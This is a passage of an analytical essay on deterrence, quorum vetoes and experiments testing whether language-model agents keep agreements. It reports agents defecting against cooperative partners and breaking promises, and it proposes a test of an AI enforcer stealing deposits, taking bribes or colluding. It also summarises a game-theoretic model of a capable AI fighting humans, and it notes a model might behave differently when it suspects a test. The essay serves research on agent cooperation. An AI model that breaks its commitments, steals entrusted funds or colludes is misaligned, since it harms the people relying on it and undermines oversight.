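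Sabotage is also unlikely to work reliably. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers can restart from a saved copy if a rival corrupts their training run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither, though he calls this a limited sample. He argues that deterring a determined state would require threatening its other assets too, with a much greater risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development but not halt it permanently, and warns that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

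Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's projects are easy targets. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. They add that fixing these weaknesses would take time and slow the project. The answer depends on AI development staying concentrated in large data centres, and on states leaving their projects exposed even when each would be safer if it alone protected its own.

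Rivals must also be able to see when to act. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, such as a clear line that nobody can cross unnoticed, and finds that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. A state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 even though they were supposed to be watching. Arnold fears that a state might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and that each side might strike early because it expected the other to.

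Abecassis adds that the proposal is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement is a recognisable line. They expect such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But a power grid failure is obvious to everyone. If a vague line concerns activity inside a rival's data centre, a state is unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

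Hendrycks and Khoja make the stronger case on attribution. A rival that sabotages a project is not retaliating, so it doesn't need to know who attacked it. A state will also hesitate to start a project that someone will probably sabotage, even if it doesn't know who. Anonymity does make the threat a weaker message, because the target doesn't know whose demands to meet.

The objection most relevant to the regress is that a state can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China threatens to sabotage an American project, the United States can threaten to punish the sabotage, and China can threaten to answer that. No higher authority decides whose threat prevails. The exchange ends when one side gives way rather than run the next risk, so the side more willing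 to risk war prevails, whether or not it kept the agreement.

Delaney later estimated the odds, assuming that the United States is ahead. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then mount attacks serious enough to delay the project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give the threat about a 25 per cent chance of working. The figures are one analyst's judgments, but they show how a threat can be plausible at every step and still probably fail.

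Some of the critics prefer to reduce what a state could gain from winning the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint. These proposals lower G in the deterrence condition instead of raising pL, so they don't require threats.

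Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, would leave punishment to the future superintelligence. States would publicly declare that any party that gains by breaking an agreement should lose more than it gained, and a superintelligence built in breach would know to apply this rule to its makers. But the defectors would train the AI and have a strong incentive to leave the rule out, so the plan depends on the AI honouring the declaration against their wishes.

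### What carries over to AI agents

The condition that G must be at most pL applies to any party that weighs gains against losses, but many of the facts behind the proposal for states do not apply to software. A data centre takes years to replace, whereas an agent with a recent backup may lose only a few minutes' work if a victim destroys the running copy. L is therefore close to 0 unless the victim can reach something that the agent or its owner cannot copy, such as money, a licence or access to a market. Agents can also act within seconds, which leaves no time for escalating warnings.

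Agents may be better than people at carrying out threats. A person may lose the will to retaliate once the harm is done, but a program can retaliate automatically, and the other party can take this into account if it can verify which program is running. The program will also retaliate after a false alarm, and two such programs could destroy a great deal before their owners noticed the mistake.

An agent that has the power to punish another can also use that power to attack it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this problem as a game in which people choose whether to trust a highly capable AI or strike first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain from fighting, peace is not an equilibrium, because people who expect a fight do better to strike first. If fighting would leave the AI worse off, peace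 is one equilibrium and mutual attack is another. Two agents that could disable each other would face the same problem, and their owners might reasonably refuse to give them that power to enforce a contract worth 2 units.

### A quorum in place of an enforcer

Agents that cannot safely threaten one another with weapons can still veto one another's actions. Any state that can sabotage a rival's project already has something like a veto. A system can build in a shared veto by requiring a quorum, the number of parties that must approve an action before it can go ahead. Cryptographers can split a signing key into seven shares so that any five can produce a valid signature but four cannot. If A and B's deposits move only with that signature, no single enforcer can move them.

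If five of seven holders must approve each payment, a wrongful payment takes five colluders, and any three holders can block a payment. In general, with n holders and a quorum of k, abuse takes k holders and blocking takes n − k + 1. Raising the quorum by one therefore means that abuse takes one more holder and deadlock takes one fewer.

The table gives illustrative odds for this. They assume that each of the seven holders independently approves a wrongful request one time in ten, and refuses or misses a legitimate one equally often.

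| Quorum | Holders needed for abuse | Holders needed to block | Chance that a wrongful request passes | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.00001% | 52% |

If wrongful and legitimate requests are equally common, five is the best quorum when a wrongful act does between 9 and 729 times as much harm as a failed legitimate one. Below that range four is better, and above it six is. A quorum of five might suit releasing a large deposit, while an irreversible action, such as giving an AI control of weapons, would justify a higher one.

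A veto gives much less protection when the act it can block is a punishment. Suppose A defects and owes B the 2 units. It would take five corrupt holders to fine an innocent A, but only three to let a guilty A off. A would pay up to 2 units to escape, or about 0.67 to each of three holders. None of them has to do anything visibly wrong, since a holder can always say that the evidence did not convince it.

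The contract therefore has to specify what happens if the holders reach no decision. If the deposits go back to whoever paid them, the party that wants a refund needs only three holders to withhold approval. If the money stays locked, three holders can demand a share of it in return for their approval. The demand is credible because they lose nothing by refusing, except any fees they would forfeit. No default is neutral, so the parties have to choose which risk to accept.

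### Who appoints the holders

When a payment needs approval from five of seven holders, no single holder can decide it, but somebody still chooses the holders. An official who can replace any of them can appoint five allies and have them approve anything. That official is then the last layer of enforcement, even though no payment needs the official's signature.

If the holders choose their own successors, the group has to police itself. If five of the seven can replace a member, five colluders can expel the other two, and then nobody inside can object. If replacement takes all seven, a corrupt holder can block its own removal.

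The parties could appoint the holders themselves, as parties to arbitration often do. Suppose A and B each choose three holders, and those six choose the seventh. If the first six always vote for the party that appointed them, a quorum of five lets A's three block every ruling against A, and B's three block every ruling against B. With a quorum of four, the seventh holder decides every dispute alone. Neither quorum avoids both deadlock and a single enforcer unless some holders will vote against the party that appointed them.

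Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. Amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by all five, so no amendment can remove a member's veto against its will. Yet the Charter gives one of the seats to "the Republic of China", and in 1971 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, decided over American opposition that the government in Beijing and not the one in Taipei should represent China. Twenty years later Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat without a vote. In both cases, control of a veto depended on whom the other states accepted as its holder.

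Anyone with access to an AI holder's software can also copy the holder. Suppose any agent may join the group and the quorum stays at five-sevenths of the members. If one owner adds three copies of its agent to the original seven, it can block everything, since the seven are now 70 per cent of the group. By adding eighteen copies, it gets 72 per cent and can approve anything. A fixed list of holders prevents this, but someone has to keep the list and check that separate names have separate owners. Seven copies of one model may also fail together, even under separate owners. And a thief who copies five shares of the signing key can use them without the holders noticing, because the holders still have theirs.

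### How the assumptions differ from those of repeated dealing

Repeated dealing also leaves enforcement to the parties, but a party can punish a breach only by withdrawing its cooperation. The three arrangements require different things of the parties.

| | Power | Information | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | Each party has something that the others want to go on receiving | Parties can learn how others behaved in the past | The parties expect to deal again, and do not know which round is last |
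| Mutual deterrence | Each party can cause enough harm, even after an attack | Parties can detect a breach, and usually the culprit, in time to respond | The violator will still have something to lose when the response comes |
| Shared veto | Nobody can act without the quorum | Holders can judge a request before they approve it | Nobody can replace or bypass the holders while the agreement lasts |

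An agent on its last task can ignore the loss of future partners, but a threat to its owner's money may still deter it, and it still needs five signatures to move a deposit. A veto can also stop a theft whose gains would exceed any penalty, because it doesn't depend on the thief fearing punishment. But a larger prize makes bribery easier. Five colluders who share 10 units equally get 2 each, while sharing 1,000 gives them 200 each. The prospect of losing 50 if caught would deter a holder offered 2 but not one offered 200.

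All three arrangements weaken as one agent grows stronger than the rest. It needs its partners less and can defend itself better against their retaliation. A veto may last longer, since even a much stronger agent cannot forge a signature without the shares. But the agent can persuade, trick or rob the holders, or reach its goal in a way that does not need their signature.

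## What experiments with AI agents show

The arguments about repeated dealing, deterrence and vetoes concern parties that weigh gains against losses. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents behave this way, mostly using language models. The experiments differ mainly in who enforces agreements. In some, the test software carries out every agreement. In others, nobody enforces them, or the agents have to punish one another at a loss to themselves.

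### Cooperation when software is the enforcer

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, makes the broadest comparison, adding three games to the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it takes 2 dollars from the other, so each wants to undercut. In the trust game, one player can invest with another, who can split the resulting 20 units or keep them all. In the public goods game, three players can each put 1 unit into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A contributor gets back only half of its unit, so each player does better by keeping its unit and sharing what the others put in.

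The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. The researchers ran each combination three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Three runs provide little evidence about any single match-up, so the averages are more reliable.

Repetition, reputation and contracts worked much as in the earlier sections. The fourth mechanism was a mediator, a program that agents can hand their moves to and whose full plan everyone knows in advance. In the running example, a good mediator cooperates for A and B if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects for B. Delegating is therefore A's best move. As with contracts, the agents proposed mediators and voted on which one to use.

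In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores average all four games.

| Mechanism | Six models in equal numbers | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners' partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
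| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most. This drove out the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, and models that played badly when there was one. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 under mediators. In some cases it identified the best move in its reasoning but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

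The main caveat is that the test software ran the mediators and contracts, so every mediator followed its published plan and every payment a contract required was made. No enforcer could shirk, take a bribe or keep the money. The gap between 0.59 for repetition and 0.80 for contracts therefore measures what a perfect enforcer that charges nothing would add. A real enforcer would add less, and if it acted on fewer than half of all breaches, the contract in the running example would not deter defection.

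After selection, the gap nearly disappears. Repetition, which needs no enforcer, brought the surviving models to 0.99. This suggests that an enforcer is most useful among agents of uneven ability, some of which play badly or unpredictably, and less useful among capable agents that expect to meet again. But the experiment's conditions favored repetition. Partners stayed the same throughout, agents had a full view of recent moves, and the continuation probability δ was 0.8, well above the threshold of 1/2 for the prisoner's dilemma.

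Perfect enforcement also did not protect agents from bad bargains. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, which was possible only at its partners' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Some agents wrote contracts that did not work. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models' contracts did so only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

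Reputation did worst, and in ways the theory does not predict. Records of past partners' partners made cooperation less common, although in theory they help a group distinguish justified punishment from unprovoked defection. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Raising δ made reputation less effective, although a longer future should make a good reputation matter more. Changing δ had little effect on how well repetition worked. This is less surprising, because the experiment used only values from 0.7 to 0.9, and cooperation is already an equilibrium at all of them.

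### Contracts in the agents' own words

Real agreements are longer and vaguer than a table of transfers. Wyse and colleagues had agents negotiate their own terms in the game where two players need each other's coloured chips to cross a board. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. Six models played on 80 boards, each model against a copy of itself.

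When the players could only promise to pay for each other's moves, they failed to deliver 32 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, and it includes players that had run out of the promised chip. In other versions, Wyse and colleagues let the players first sign a contract, which either a program or the language-model judge enforced.

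| | No contract | Contract run by a program | Contract read by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Games in which both players reached the goal | 60% | 79% | 57% |
| Failed promises, among those outside the contract | 32% | 29% | 33% |

The last row suggests that contracts did not make the agents more reliable. The program helped because it replaced many promises with automatic transfers. When the agents still relied on promises, they failed to keep them about as often as before.

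The judge made few mistakes. Wyse and colleagues found three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, each because it had confused one tile with a nearby one, though this count leaves out any moves it wrongly refused. The contracts it enforced still did badly on boards where each player needed two chips from the other, because the terms left out about a third of what the players needed. Both players reached the goal in only 46 per cent of the judge's games on these boards, compared with 61 per cent with no contract. The contracts covered only about 1.3 moves per player, whether a program or a judge enforced them, so the players still had to trade. They traded less under the judge, and when models turned down a trade in those games, they cited the contract as their reason 94 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent when a program enforced it.

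Some boards gave one player control of both tiles next to the goal. Once that player had secured its own route, it no longer needed its partner, and it broke 30 per cent of its promises on these boards. The rate fell to 21 per cent when the players had signed a different contract, which let each pay the other for helping it to finish. The player in control is in the same position as an agent in the last round of a repeated game. A payment that arrives only at the end gives it a reason to keep cooperating, provided that something guarantees the payment, as the software did here.

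Wyse and colleagues ran each board once per model, except GPT-4.1, which played each board five times. They did not pair different models or let the same players meet again.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested contracts between AI agents without an enforcer. In their test, ContractSim, one language model plays a customer and another a supplier. They negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production while prices change, food spoils and some deliveries are lost. Nothing executes the contract for them, so each side decides at every step whether to comply.

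The agents wrote good contracts when little was uncertain. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. Unless prompted, the agents also failed to add clauses for foreseeable problems. In the performance stage, they defected against cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. Making the contracts easier to satisfy did not change this, so most breaches were probably not by suppliers that had tried and failed to comply.

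Defection fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent when the prompt told the agents not to defect or gave them institutional incentives against it, but the agents also earned substantially less. An owner who wants the highest profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and the other agent cannot see the prompt.

Sajja and colleagues note that complying with a single contract that has no enforcer may not be rational for an individual party, even if both sides would be better off if both complied. Repeated dealing, reputation, arbitration or penalties can make compliance rational. With repeated dealing, a party has reason to comply because it would lose its later contracts if it breached.

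Within a single contract, one benchmark player complies until it observes a violation and then protects its own interests. Two features of the test limit how well this strategy can discipline a supplier. The supplier can lose only the rest of the contract, which shrinks to nothing by the final delivery. And only the supplier knows how likely spoilage and lost shipments are, so a customer who receives too little may be unable to tell a breach from bad luck. Both limits would also apply to many one-off deals between agents that belong to strangers.

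### Agents that punish one another

If no outside party enforces an agreement, the agents can enforce it themselves. Research on this began with agents that learn by trial and error. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) put such agents in a world with a berry whose poison took effect only after a delay. The agents learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and others punished those who did. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the group's results further because the agents got more practice at punishing. But the game rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so none had a reason to leave the job to others.

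In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven language model agents played a 15-round public goods game in which punishing others used up their own tokens. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared among the members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent either gave another agent 1 token or took away 3. Agents' labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

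With all seven agents in the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes nothing saves 20 tokens and loses about 4.6 from its share of the pot, so it gains about 15.4. If each of the other six spent one punishment token on it, it would lose 18 tokens, which cancels the gain. Rewards would have the same effect if each of the six gave every contributor about 2.6 tokens a round and gave free riders none. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys 4, counting itself and the 3 it removes. But giving either one leaves an agent with fewer tokens, so every agent has a reason to be a second-order free rider and leave the sanctioning to others.

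The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in 2006.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
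| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B reached the human level of cooperation with almost no punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that a preference for rewards shows an understanding of deterrence, and suspect that the models may simply favour positive interactions. That matters once some agents are determined to cheat, because withholding a small reward would not deter an agent that gains 15 tokens a round. The o3-mini agents always joined the group with sanctions but still contributed only about half their tokens, so allowing sanctions did not guarantee that members would use them well.

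In a 2025 study, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models cooperate less well than ordinary ones. Tewolde and colleagues later found in CoopEval that newer models defect in one-off games with or without reasoning. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because the 2025 study gave the agents no goal, whereas CoopEval told them to maximise their own points. GPT-4o never contributed 5 tokens or fewer in the 2025 study, but it kept its unit about 80 per cent of the time in CoopEval's public goods game. The 2025 study also had repeated rounds and sanctions, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. The study used models available early that year, and two of the reasoning models had only one run each.

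Other agents contributed less when they could punish each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round game for four players. Each token contributed to the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In one condition, players could then anonymously pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. This option raises people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

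Some of the models also punished the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and the link was strongest at 1.5 billion parameters. Human free riders sometimes do this in revenge, to punish those who had punished them, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the pattern appeared in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. The 32-billion model instead punished low contributors, but contributions did not rise there either.

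A group whose members fine its best contributors is worse off than one with no sanctions, because the fines take away a reason to contribute. But the evidence on whom the models punish is thin. Teo's study is a working draft and covers only one family of fairly small models. The link between contributions and punishment changed considerably when he reworded the prompt, and the software counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment. Teo calls the finding on whom the models punish a secondary observation that needs replication.

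A third experiment gave the agents the duty to enforce. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) simulated eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, who ate out in groups of four and split the bill. An agent could order a cheap meal, which counted as cooperating, or an expensive one that the others helped to pay for. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies:

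- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, and then cooperates without punishing others.
- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A moralist cooperates and punishes defectors, agents that fail to punish defectors, and agents that fail to punish those.

The moralist strategy is the strongest form of the metanorm and adds one level of duties to Axelrod's version. The strategies come from a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else", as the paper's title puts it.

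After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and might copy the other's strategy. An agent that had earned 1 unit less had about a 73 per cent chance of switching, and one that had earned the same switched half the time. When the researchers let the language model choose how severe punishments were, reluctant cooperators took over. When a punishment took 3 or 6 units from its target and 1 from the punisher, punishing strategies replaced them. In two of these four runs the moralists took over completely, and in the other two they coexisted with cooperator-punishers. This fits the theory, because once everyone cooperates there is nobody to punish, so the two strategies earn the same and chance decides which spreads.

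The agents always ordered what their strategies required, and they punished almost as reliably. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to assign punishment to some of the agents, but it doesn't show that agents would punish without being told to, since the prompt instructed them to do so. Agents stopped punishing only when a formula had them copy another strategy. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran only six simulations of ten meals each and call their results preliminary.

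### An enforcer with something to steal

These games come closest to testing the enforcer's own choices, because the punishing agents could shirk. No agent in any of the six language-model experiments held other agents' deposits that it could keep, and no enforcer was offered a bribe. The programs, mediators and judge that enforced contracts had nothing to gain from cheating.

A test of an enforcer that can steal could start from the running example. The design and numbers here are illustrative. A third language model, E, charges A and B 0.5 units each per round to enforce their contract, and holds a deposit from both. After each round, E can enforce the contract, do nothing, accept a payment to rule falsely, or keep the deposits. A and B see what happens to their money and can leave.

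The limit on what an enforcer can be trusted with can be tested. If E earns fees of 1 unit a round and δ is 0.8, it loses 4 units of future income when its customers leave. A self-interested E should therefore be honest while it holds less than 4 units and steal when it holds more. If the customers notice only half of all thefts, the limit should fall to 2 units. If E knows that the current round is the last, it should steal any amount. The test would vary the deposits, the fees and the chance of detection, and record the deposit at which E starts to steal.

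The existing results give little reason to expect agents to match the theory closely. Teo's largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, as theory predicts, but it did not defect in the final round even when the prompt announced it. An enforcer like that might return the deposits at the end even if it would gain by keeping them. The agents Sajja and colleagues tested readily breached contracts that their partners were keeping, so an enforcer built on one of those models might steal well below the limit.

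A model that stayed honest far above the limit would look like one of Hurwicz's intervenors, who enforce the rules because they want to. But it might instead have overlooked the chance to steal, or suspected a test. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by listing theft among the permitted moves, asking the model afterwards which move would have earned it the most, and repeating the game in settings that look less like an experiment.

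Shirking and bribery need separate measurements. If checking the evidence costs E 0.2 units of its income, researchers can count how often E rules without checking it. To test for bribery, they can let A defect and offer E a share of the proceeds. A would pay at most 2 units to escape the transfer, while E would lose 4 if B left and the contract ended, so an E that weighed its future income would refuse. The refusal depends on B leaving, so the experiment also has to test how customers behave. With several pairs of customers, researchers could measure whether those that had lost nothing left along with the victims.

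The test could also replace E with three arbiters that must agree before any money moves. Running it once with three copies of one model and once with three different models would show whether copies collude more easily, as they might if each can predict what the others will do.

Such a test would need many more runs than the existing experiments. If an enforcer returned the deposits in all of three runs, the number CoopEval used for each combination, its true rate of theft could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Fifty runs without theft would lower that limit to about 6 per cent, and about 3,000 would be needed to rule out a rate above one in a thousand.
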